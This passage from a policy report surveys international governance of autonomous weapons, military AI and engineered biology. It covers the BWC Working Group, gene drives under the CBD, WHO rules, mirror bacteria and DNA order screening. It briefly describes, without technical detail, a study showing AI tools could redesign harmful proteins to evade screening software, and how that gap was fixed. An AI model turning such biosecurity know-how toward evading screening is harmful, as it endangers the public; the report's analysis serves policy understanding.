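
For autonomous weapons, no government has yet taken the role that Canada and Norway played. These weapons are also harder to distinguish from other weapons than mines are. A mine is a recognisable object, and its victims are easy to show to the public. Autonomy can be a software function in a drone that can also be operated remotely, so an inspector may not be able to tell by examining the drone which mode its users intend to use.

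### The wider military AI track

States discuss other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and decision support, separately from autonomous weapons. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue cannot address these uses because their mandate is non-military. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems and asked the Secretary-General to report on their opportunities and risks, but it set no limits on what armed forces may build.

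The Netherlands and South Korea also began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and both the United States and China declined. Support fell even though no state had a veto at REAIM and the text created no legal duties. Consensus rules therefore explain only part of the difficulty, since governments that do not want limits on their use of military AI can also refuse to sign.

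### Whether rules need the main military powers

Singapore's delegate made the clearest case for consensus. He said that many considered a binding instrument the gold standard, but that a premature one would fall short of that standard. He argued that it would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out.

The landmine treaty gives this argument mixed support. The United States never joined, but it has used almost no antipersonnel mines since 1991, and the legal trade in them has largely ended. A treaty can therefore affect countries that reject it, by making a weapon disreputable and harder to buy. But the landmine treaty has had less influence on countries when they are at war or fear one. Russia, which also never joined, has used mines extensively in Ukraine. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, and five countries that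 border Russia, including Finland and Poland, have since left the treaty.

Autonomous weapons may be even harder to restrict than mines, because armed forces see them as an advantage in future wars, whereas many had come to see mines as having limited military value. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would probably do little to restrain those three in a war. It could do more to slow the weapons' spread to smaller armies, armed groups and criminal organisations, a danger the UN human rights office raised before the conference. Parties could ban production and exports on their own territory whether or not the major powers agreed.

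Twelve years of talks under the consensus rule have kept the military powers involved and produced a shared description of the weapons, which any later treaty could use. But those powers have accepted no new legal limits in that time, so their participation has not yet made any rules effective. Singapore's argument justifies waiting only if they are likely to accept limits eventually. The experts' recommendation on legal force, due by 2028, will test whether they are, and a single state will again be able to block it.

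## Engineered biology under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC's parties decide by consensus, as the CCW's do, but they already have a binding ban. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It had 188 parties in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). The parties disagree about how to check that every state obeys the treaty, how to keep up with the science, and how much help states with advanced biotechnology owe the others. A Working Group has been trying to settle these questions since 2023.

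### How the ban covers organisms nobody has made yet

Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise applies whatever the agent's origin or method of production, and it also covers weapons and equipment for delivering such agents. The treaty relies on what specialists call the general purpose criterion instead of a list of banned pathogens. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, everything relevant to the treaty is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a small sample of anthrax bacteria, but a state could not justify keeping tonnes of them.

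The criterion also covers organisms that scientists design with AI. In August 2026, Lewis described new viruses that American researchers had designed with AI to attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. Those viruses are lawful because their purpose is peaceful. A government that used the same method to design a virus to attack people would break the treaty, although nobody in 1972 could have described the technique. States therefore do not need to amend the BWC each time biology advances. The disadvantage is that purpose is much harder to observe than a banned object.

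States also promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone or help anyone acquire them (Article III), and to prohibit and prevent them on their own territory (Article IV). National laws under Article IV extend the ban to companies and individuals. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited, but the BWC's parties have since agreed that the treaty effectively bans their use too.

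### What the treaty lacks

The BWC has no inspectorate, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague whose inspectors visit chemical plants. A BWC party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or its ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992.

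Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody verifies the declarations, and many states do not submit them. The parties also have no standing scientific body, and the treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has only four staff.

In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports, the analyst Richard Guthrie writes that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and that the BWC played a major part in this. It is hard to know how large a part, because armed forces had other reasons to avoid these weapons. Lewis, for example, argues that the weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and may infect the attacker.

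### Why the verification protocol collapsed in 2001

In 1991, the parties began looking for a way to verify compliance with the treaty and asked government experts to examine the technical options. The experts assessed 21 measures, including inspections, sampling and satellite surveillance. They concluded in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help. A special conference in 1994 then created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate further measures, possibly including binding ones.

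By spring 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have made short visits to some of them and investigated suspected violations at a state's request.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text that July and said further drafting could not fix it. He had three main objections. The protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide a small programme in an undeclared building or behind legitimate research. Visits could expose biodefence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. The protocol could also weaken American and allied controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

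Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every violation to be useful. Declarations and visits would have made cheating harder and riskier, and governments would have learned more than they could from voluntary declarations. The text let a host limit what visitors saw and left export decisions to each government. Critics of the American position also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and weaker visits, then complained that the result was weak.

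The American point about detection was sound, and the 1993 experts had also been cautious about what any one measure could show. But it was a weaker reason for abandoning the talks, since the alternative was no verification at all. Some other governments also had reservations, so the text might have failed even with American support. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other states refused, and the president of that year's review conference suspended it for twelve months. The mandate still exists on paper, and when states set up the present Working Group, they specified that it did not replace the Ad Hoc Group.

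### The Working Group and its seven areas

The Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group by consensus in December 2022. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said its main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock and putting verification back on the agenda. The US government said the outcome lacked some improvements it had proposed but was a step forward, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

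The group's task is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", in seven areas:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness in case of an attack
- organisation, institutions and finance

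States gave the Convention's working group fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish its work by the end of 2025. The group works by consensus.

The BWC Working Group has mostly been deciding which body should take up verification next. In the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, proposed another group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures. It would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and remote inspections, investigations of alleged violations, and possibly a permanent organisation. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, so even if everything goes to plan, states would be deciding on verification measures 31 years after the protocol collapsed.

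### The proposed science mechanism

The science and technology mechanism is closer to completion. Under the October 2025 draft, it would have two standing bodies. Every party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and survey the topics that states assign. A Reporting Committee of 25 experts would study the same topics in more depth and make findings and recommendations. If a subject needed outside specialists, states could approve a temporary working group of up to 15 people.

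The experts would look for developments that could help someone make a biological weapon and for those that could help states implement the treaty, such as better ways of detecting disease. They would also advise on how to govern research and educate scientists. A review conference would choose the broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could assign topics within them. In August 2026, negotiators agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

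This mechanism would have some advantages over the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. It could make recommendations, which the Panel is not supposed to do, and its members could come from defence and military organisations, whereas the Panel cannot study military AI. But governments would have more control over the mechanism's membership. They would nominate all the candidates and appoint the Reporting Committee at the review conference, although members would serve as individuals and disclose conflicts of interest.

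The main unresolved question is whether the experts must also work by consensus. At the February 2026 session, some delegations wanted consensus reports, though many of them accepted that a report could record divergent views. Others, including the chair, thought a scientific judgement was different from a political one. The October draft required consensus but also required reports to include minority views. Under that compromise, one expert could not suppress a finding but could still delay a report by disputing how it presents the disagreement.

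### Why cooperation and assistance are part of the package

Under Article X, the parties promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. *BWC Article X* (2025) argues that, without a protocol or an institution, each state has had to interpret this duty for itself. Many developing countries consider the promise half of the original bargain, in which they gave up biological weapons in return for expected access to biotechnology.

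The proposed cooperation mechanism would help states carry out the duty. A steering group of 20 states would select projects, and a meeting of all the parties would approve them as a single package. The projects could train scientists, equip laboratories or improve disease surveillance. A voluntary fund would pay for them, with recipients encouraged to contribute 5% or 10% of the cost, depending on their circumstances. India told the August session that contributions to the fund were compulsory in the original proposal and became voluntary during the search for consensus.

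States treat this mechanism and the science mechanism as a package because either side would have less reason to agree to the other's mechanism once it had its own. Western governments have generally put more emphasis on science advice and compliance, and many developing countries on cooperation. In 2022 the parties therefore commissioned both mechanisms in nearly identical paragraphs. In August 2026 negotiators reordered some paragraphs so that the two draft decisions would mirror each other.

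The text as a whole works the same way. The secretariat highlights passages in yellow once delegates agree on them informally, and in green once the full meeting does. But even green text is only provisional, so if the whole report fails, no state is committed to any part of it. This makes it safer to offer a concession early, but one unresolved paragraph can hold up all the others.

### Who has held up agreement

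Guthrie wrote in August 2026 that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft, and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

The missed deadline of December 2025 is harder to attribute to particular states, because delegates were still far from a finished text that one country could veto. The chair had circulated a 29-page draft on 1 December. By the close of the fourth day's main meeting, the first reading had reached only page 15, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the session ended without a final report. States scheduled an extra session for February 2026, which also ended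 without a report.

The 2026 records also show the United States objecting to particular passages, sometimes alone.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | What verification should cover | The United States proposed only Articles I and II, on the ban itself and the destruction of stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope |
| 17 August | Mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China promotes | The United States proposed deleting it. China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge" |
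| 18 August | Whether the cooperation fund could take money from donors that are not parties, such as the EU | The United States objected. All the other speakers favoured a wider pool |
| 18 August | Wording on the geographical balance of the science experts | The United States alone did not join the consensus |
| 21 August | A paragraph on the science mechanism | Russia rejected new compromise wording, linking it to the rule of consensus |
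| 21 August | Reports on cooperation | The United States wanted the responsible body to have the option of reporting. Iran wanted an obligation |

In the dispute over donors, the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Guthrie found the American concerns unclear and thought they might reflect a change in national policy.

Some states also defended positions that had little to do with the great powers. Spain said that "gender balance" among the experts was already a concession and refused to dilute it further. Uganda's delegate, whose country has frequent disease outbreaks, said he would be shocked if experts discussed such matters without adequate representation from countries like his, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Small delegations had trouble covering parallel meetings. Australia could not immediately accept one compromise because its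 delegates had been unable to attend them all, though it agreed within the hour.

### The ninth session and the dispute over transfer controls

The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, started badly. Delegates reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, and the chair ended the first day early, telling them to decide "if they want to be serious". The talks went better once he moved the hardest subjects into small groups. By the end, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, but agreement was further off than that figure suggests because the remaining text included some of the oldest disputes.

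The hardest of these is about transfer controls, the licences that governments require for exports of pathogens, equipment and know-how. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Exporting governments say that Article III obliges them to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon, and that only they can make that decision. More than 40 of them coordinate their lists of controlled goods through an informal body called the Australia Group. Importing countries reply that Article X gives them a right to peaceful technology, and that exporters can deny it for political reasons without proving their suspicions. Some want a way to challenge refusals. In the Working Group, this dispute is tied to another about "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council.

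Both sides can cite earlier review conferences, where the parties said several times that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes, but also called for effective national export controls. Neither principle is enough to settle whether a particular transfer should go ahead. An exporter may have intelligence about a buyer that it cannot disclose, and an honest buyer may have no way to prove that the suspicion is wrong.

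India and Norway led the small group on this subject. India told the final meeting that the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany had been on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. Together they drafted a provisional compromise under which states would discuss cooperation and its difficulties in the new mechanism. Cuba then asked to call those difficulties "obstacles" rather than "challenges", and the United States was not ready to accept the passage before considering the whole text. The parties agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, except for one of its two sub-paragraphs, after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said. Reusing old language helped because no government had to admit to changing its position, but it did not resolve the underlying disagreement.

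### What passes to the review conference in 2027

The Working Group's tenth and final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. As of 4 December, it had not begun. A Meeting of States Parties, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference.

If the Working Group adopts its report, the review conference will receive draft decisions to create the two mechanisms and the new verification group, which it will also have to approve by consensus. Meyer wants the decisions to be ready for immediate use. Otherwise, he warned in August, the 2027 conference might only start another process, and states would have to wait until 2032 to put the results into practice. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that new mechanisms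 will matter only if states give them enough resources, expertise and political support.

If the group fails, Bencini expects the process to "implode" and return to where it stood in 2021, because states would not repeat the effort. Guthrie also doubts that many states would commit another four years. He heard individual delegates wonder whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. The protocol has no equivalent of the convention's Article X, so science advice would not have to wait for a matching agreement on cooperation. However, it prohibits only the use of biological weapons, so it would suit investigations after an attack but do little about a laboratory secretly designing a pathogen.

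### The American offer and the difficulty of verification

Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi et al., 2025) cites the pledge as one sign of growing momentum around the treaty. The pledge was a notable change for the government that had rejected the protocol in 2001. But Trump did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after it raised an alarm.

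No detailed American design appears to have become public since then. In the Working Group, the United States has tried to limit verification to Articles I and II, and in August 2026 it questioned the phrase "legally-binding". The narrower scope is consistent with Trump's offer, since those articles contain the core ban. The questions about legal force are harder to reconcile with it, because software can analyse only the data it receives, and states that hide a weapons programme are unlikely to volunteer the relevant records.

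Without a design, technical experts cannot judge whether the American system would work, but the general problem of verification is well understood. Under the general purpose criterion, a verifier has to establish both what a laboratory is doing and why. There may also be no stockpile to count, because a state can keep a small seed culture and grow a large quantity when needed. Lewis notes that earlier efforts at control considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment can produce biological agents.

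AI could still help with parts of the work, such as comparing a state's declarations with its scientific publications, trade records and satellite images, and pointing out inconsistencies. Researchers have also trained programs to recognise signs of engineering in DNA and to guess which laboratory designed it, which could help investigators after a suspicious outbreak. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute and the treaty's secretariat held discussions in Geneva on how such scientific tools could support the convention (UNIDIR, 2026).

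False alarms would be a serious problem, because illegal programmes are rare and legitimate laboratories are common. Suppose a system screened 10,000 laboratories, five of which were working on weapons. If it caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 100 of its 105 warnings would be false. Someone would then have to visit the laboratories or question their staff, and Lewis argues that verification from a distance is difficult without the state's consent. He cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to show weapons production. The United States suspected chemical weapons rather than biological ones, but the example shows that remote evidence can badly mislead a government.

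Governments would also have to trust the system. Iran or China would have little reason to accept an accusation based on American software they could not examine, and the United States would presumably distrust a Chinese system for the same reason. States could address this by jointly testing shared software on facilities whose activities they already know. The October 2025 draft would encourage voluntary trials of verification measures with industry and ask the new verification group to consider how scientific advances might make better measures possible.

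AI is therefore more promising for deciding where to ask questions than for replacing inspectors. That would fit the conclusion of the 1993 experts, who expected useful verification to come from several measures together. But the United States would need other governments to agree on the data, the visits and the response to a warning. The forum for those talks depends on a report that the Working Group has not yet adopted.

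## Engineered biology in health, environment and science bodies

The BWC bans engineered organisms intended as weapons. Most people who engineer organisms have peaceful aims, and their work raises different questions, such as whether an organism would damage an ecosystem, whether it could escape from a laboratory, and whether anyone should make it. Governments deal with these questions in separate bodies, often through different ministries. A mosquito engineered to stop malaria, for example, is an environmental matter under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) and a health matter at the World Health Organization (WHO).

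| Body | Main question about an engineered organism | Strongest instrument |
|---|---|---|
| BWC | Does anyone hold it for a hostile purpose? | Binding ban |
| CBD | Could it harm biodiversity? | Binding protocol on modified organisms |
| WHO | Could it endanger human health? | Pandemic Agreement, which needs 60 ratifications |
| UNESCO | Is it ethical to make it? | Advice and non-binding recommendations |

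### The Convention on Biological Diversity

States adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in 1992 to conserve nature, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It has 196 parties, but the United States, which has the largest biotechnology industry, has never ratified it. A supplementary agreement, the Cartagena Protocol, took effect in 2003 and generally requires exporters to get the importing country's consent before first shipping a living modified organism intended for release there.

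The parties have discussed synthetic biology for well over a decade and set up an expert group on it in 2014, according to IPS's *Biodiversity Meet Suggests Guidelines on Synthetic Biology* (2024). Their conferences make substantive decisions by consensus. These decisions guide governments but usually do not bind them.

#### The 2018 decision on gene drives

An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half of its offspring. With an engineered gene drive, nearly all of them inherit it, so a trait can spread through a wild population over successive generations. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024 by WHO's count. Critics worry about this ability to spread because mosquitoes cross borders, so one government's approval could affect its neighbours, and because nobody has a proven way to recall a drive after release.

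Some campaign groups wanted a moratorium on gene-drive releases. At their 2018 conference in Egypt, the parties instead called on governments to take a precautionary approach and consider a release, even an experimental one, only once scientists had assessed the risks of that particular case and measures to manage them were in place. Where appropriate, the government should also seek the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, or their approval and involvement. These conditions are demanding but still allow researchers the possibility of a trial, and each government judges for itself whether it has met them.

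Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Target Malaria, a research project developing them, hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. Burkina Faso suspended the project's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, but Uganda has approved imports of modified mosquitoes without a gene drive for controlled studies. National governments therefore still make the decisions that matter most in practice.

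In 2024, governments also adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) called the result a turning point. Brinda Dass, a member of the expert group that worked on the guidance, told IPS that almost all African delegations had accepted it. She was not neutral, since she also led gene-drive policy at an American foundation. Burkina Faso's decision a year later illustrates that governments can agree on how to assess a technology without wanting to use it.

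#### The dispute over horizon scanning

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2018 that synthetic biology needed horizon scanning, a systematic search for new technologies before anyone asks to use them. They set up a process for this in 2022. In October 2023, according to the convention, a new group of experts identified 17 trends and chose five for closer study. Four were technical: gene drives, self-limiting insects, vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, and the use of AI in synthetic biology. The fifth was the unequal participation of developing countries. Experts in an environmental forum were examining the combination of AI and engineered biology two years before the UN created its scientific panel on AI.

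At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided to draw up a "thematic action plan" on building capacity, transferring technology and sharing knowledge, according to the convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026). Third World Network, a research and campaign group critical of synthetic biology, says they did not explicitly continue the scanning.

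The two sides then argued over what kind of capacity developing countries need. In the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), supporters of the research said that countries needed help to develop and benefit from synthetic biology "rather than additional assessments or dedicated horizon-scanning exercises". Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) recommended building the plan around assessment and regulation, including biosecurity. Indigenous representatives also pointed out, in IIFB's *Agenda Item 5. Synthetic biology* (2026), that many wild species are sacred to their communities and that little is known about how engineered microbes and corals would interact with native species.

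Supporters of gene-drive research prefer to assess each application separately. That works well once a developer has a specific organism and a proposed place of release, but it is less useful for noticing that a whole class of organisms, such as those designed with AI, may need new rules. A ministry with few specialists is especially likely to miss this, which is the best reason for countries to scan for such developments together. But scanning takes money and experts' time, and its subject is hard to define. The expert group that met in 2026 found it unclear which applications count as synthetic biology (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026).

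The same report illustrates another difficulty with expert advice, which is that excluding everyone with a stake in the field might also exclude many of the people who understand it best. One member disclosed an active patent on gene-drive technology, and two others held related intellectual property. The secretariat decided that all three could still take part objectively.

Delegates to the Convention on Biological Diversity discussed synthetic biology again in Nairobi in the summer of 2026. The text they sent to the next conference suggests that they did not reach widespread consensus. It still had square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, around the passages on the need for regular scanning and on a further in-person meeting of the expert group. Third World Network reported that delegates had run out of time to resolve their main differences. The convention's secretariat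 nevertheless listed synthetic biology among the issues with "widespread consensus" afterwards, in *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026).

That conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. No party therefore blocked the final wording, but the magazine did not report what the parties had decided about horizon scanning. Money for nature protection dominated the conference, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long review of the results, has no separate section on synthetic biology. The parties will next meet in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028.

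### The World Health Organization

WHO can spread good practice among health ministries and laboratories in almost every country, but it has no power to inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, published in September 2022, covers laboratory accidents, theft, deliberate misuse and dual-use research.

WHO's main idea is that scientists should share responsibility with governments, funders, universities, companies and publishers, each of which can intervene at a particular stage. Before paying for a project, a funder can ask whether the results might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A university can review the work as it proceeds, since unexpected results may change the answer, and a journal can consider how much technical detail to print. WHO left countries to adapt these tools to their own laws and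 resources, which makes the framework usable in very different research systems. But the framework is voluntary, and WHO does not check who follows it.

At the 2024 World Health Assembly, WHO's member states adopted a resolution on managing biological risk in laboratories. It built on a 2005 resolution about laboratory biosafety and gave more attention to security and new technology. By adopting it, governments endorsed much of WHO's earlier guidance. However, the resolution only urged countries to strengthen their oversight, and did not create inspections or a common list of experiments that need approval.

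#### What the Pandemic Agreement leaves out

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 has more legal force, because it will bind the states that ratify it. A committee of the Health Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. Its parties commit to strengthening laboratory risk management, under their own national laws, to prevent accidental exposure to pathogens, their misuse and their release. The agreement sets no specific rules for engineering pathogens, and it does not require governments to license risky experiments or require companies to check orders for synthetic DNA.

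The negotiators had other priorities. They began work during the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries had bought most of the early vaccine supply, and they bargained hardest over who would get medical products in the next one. The unresolved argument about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory probably also made them reluctant to discuss research rules.

The agreement's main bargain is the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Countries will quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers will make 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it donated. States left the details to an annex, which negotiators were due to submit to the Health Assembly in May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the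 annex.

States also left the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" to the annex, so the agreement itself does not settle how the system treats engineered pathogens. There is a good case for including them, because doctors in an outbreak need samples and vaccines whether the pathogen came from a bat or a laboratory, and its origin may remain unknown for months.

However, a published genetic sequence can help someone recreate a pathogen without a sample. The agreement refers to biosafety, biosecurity and export controls but leaves the standards to existing law. In the talks on the annex, many developing countries wanted users of sequence data to register, so that companies could not profit from the data without sharing the benefits. Many scientists and richer countries worried that registration would slow research. Registration would also help identify who had downloaded a dangerous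 sequence, though few delegations seem to have wanted it for that reason.

Experience under the Convention on Biological Diversity gives developing countries reason to be cautious. In 2024 its parties agreed on a fund through which companies would pay for using genetic data from nature, but Carbon Brief reported that the fund was nearly empty two years later.

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO, which advises on laboratory risk, in January 2026. It is also outside the treaty that deals with modified organisms. The BWC is the only one of the three in which it still takes part as a member. This makes the BWC more important, though it has the strictest consensus rule.

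### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each main type of molecule. Chemists already make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism, which would consist entirely of these opposite forms.

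In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose key molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a 299-page technical report. They argued that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise the bacteria, and that natural enemies might not be able to control them. If the bacteria also found enough nutrients, they could spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. The scientists thought that making mirror bacteria would take at least a decade.

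They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. They did not ask for an end to all work on mirror molecules. The warning carried weight partly because some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and had given up.

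The issue of mirror cells reached an international body within about a year. In 2025, scientists debated it at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating such cells. By comparison, the CBD's parties took four years to establish a process for horizon scanning after agreeing that it was needed.

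This alarm spread quickly for several reasons. The people who raised it agreed on the problem and made a single request, like the expert communities Haas describes. No company sells mirror bacteria, so hardly anyone would lose money from a ban, and a non-profit organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, was set up to support the discussions. The speed is less impressive because the bioethics committee that agreed is made up of independent experts who advise UNESCO. Its recommendation does not commit UNESCO's member states or require any government to change its laws.

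Not all scientists accepted the case for acting now. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told *The New York Times* that doing so was like banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Others accepted that mirror bacteria could be dangerous but disagreed about which steps towards making them to restrict. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs far easier to produce, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror versions of enzymes, has defended research on mirror molecules.

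A possible reply to Ellington, in defence of the *Science* paper, is that a restriction disrupts little while nobody depends on the work, and would come too late after an accidental release. That argument supports banning the final step better than it supports banning useful chemistry many steps earlier.

Existing treaties would probably not stop a well-meaning laboratory from taking the final step in creating a mirror bacterium. The Biological Weapons Convention would not forbid it, since the purpose would be peaceful. The Cartagena Protocol would probably cover the bacterium as a modified organism, but its main controls concern shipment between countries and release into the environment, so most of them might not apply if the organism never officially left the laboratory. WHO's framework would apply only as advice. Unless national law restricted the work, the laboratory and its funders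 would decide whether to go ahead.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A researcher can send a DNA sequence to a company online and receive the molecule within days or weeks. This saves much laboratory work, but it could also let someone obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen without access to a sample. Many companies therefore screen their orders. Software compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff examine suspicious matches and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order.

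No treaty specifically requires companies to screen DNA orders. Governments could make screening compulsory to meet part of their duties under the BWC and Security Council resolution 1540, but neither specifically requires it. The CBD deals with living organisms more than with the short pieces of DNA that companies sell, and WHO has no authority over those companies.

The industry filled part of the gap itself. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. This arrangement's weakness is as much economic as technical, because members pay for software and expert reviewers, while a supplier that skips both can deliver faster and charge less. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can also try another, possibly in a different country.

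Other private efforts have tried to lower the cost of screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, launched in 2024 and offers free screening software. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical standard the same year. These efforts help suppliers that want to screen but do not affect those that don't.

National rules vary widely:

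- **United States.** In 2024 the government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.
- **European Union.** The European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

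The American approach used the government's power as a customer, which can change the market without a new law. It did not cover privately funded buyers. The European proposal would cover them, but EU law cannot govern a sale when both the supplier and the customer are outside the EU.

AI has made it harder to decide what screening software should look for. In *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. They worked on computers and did not make the proteins. They and the software's developers then improved the programs, which caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The researchers also limited access to the most sensitive data. The study supports both sides of the argument about regulation, because companies and scientists repaired much of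 the weakness without waiting for governments, but only suppliers that screen can benefit.

Governments would still have to address some legitimate objections to an international rule on screening DNA orders. Companies want to keep their customers' designs confidential. Experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous enough to flag, and too long a list would delay harmless research. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so governments would need rules for the manufacturers of those machines. These problems do not justify different safety standards in neighbouring countries, since DNA orders cross borders easily.

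It is less clear which body should write the rule. The BWC's parties have the closest mandate but cannot agree on their own package of measures, and the United States belongs to neither WHO nor the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). The bracketed draft at the CBD's Nairobi talks included a modest first step, a proposal to take stock of what other international bodies are responsible for in synthetic biology.

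## Disputed evidence and weak incentives to prevent rare disasters

Even if states agreed on which body should write a rule for DNA orders, they would still have to agree that the danger justified one, which is difficult when the disaster has never happened. A government that acts early relies on weak data and may burden useful research needlessly, while one that waits for strong data may get it only from the disaster itself. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Well-meaning governments face it as much as obstructive ones do. Governments also have a weaker incentive to act because each country pays for its own prevention while most of the benefit goes to others.

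### How governments argue from uncertainty

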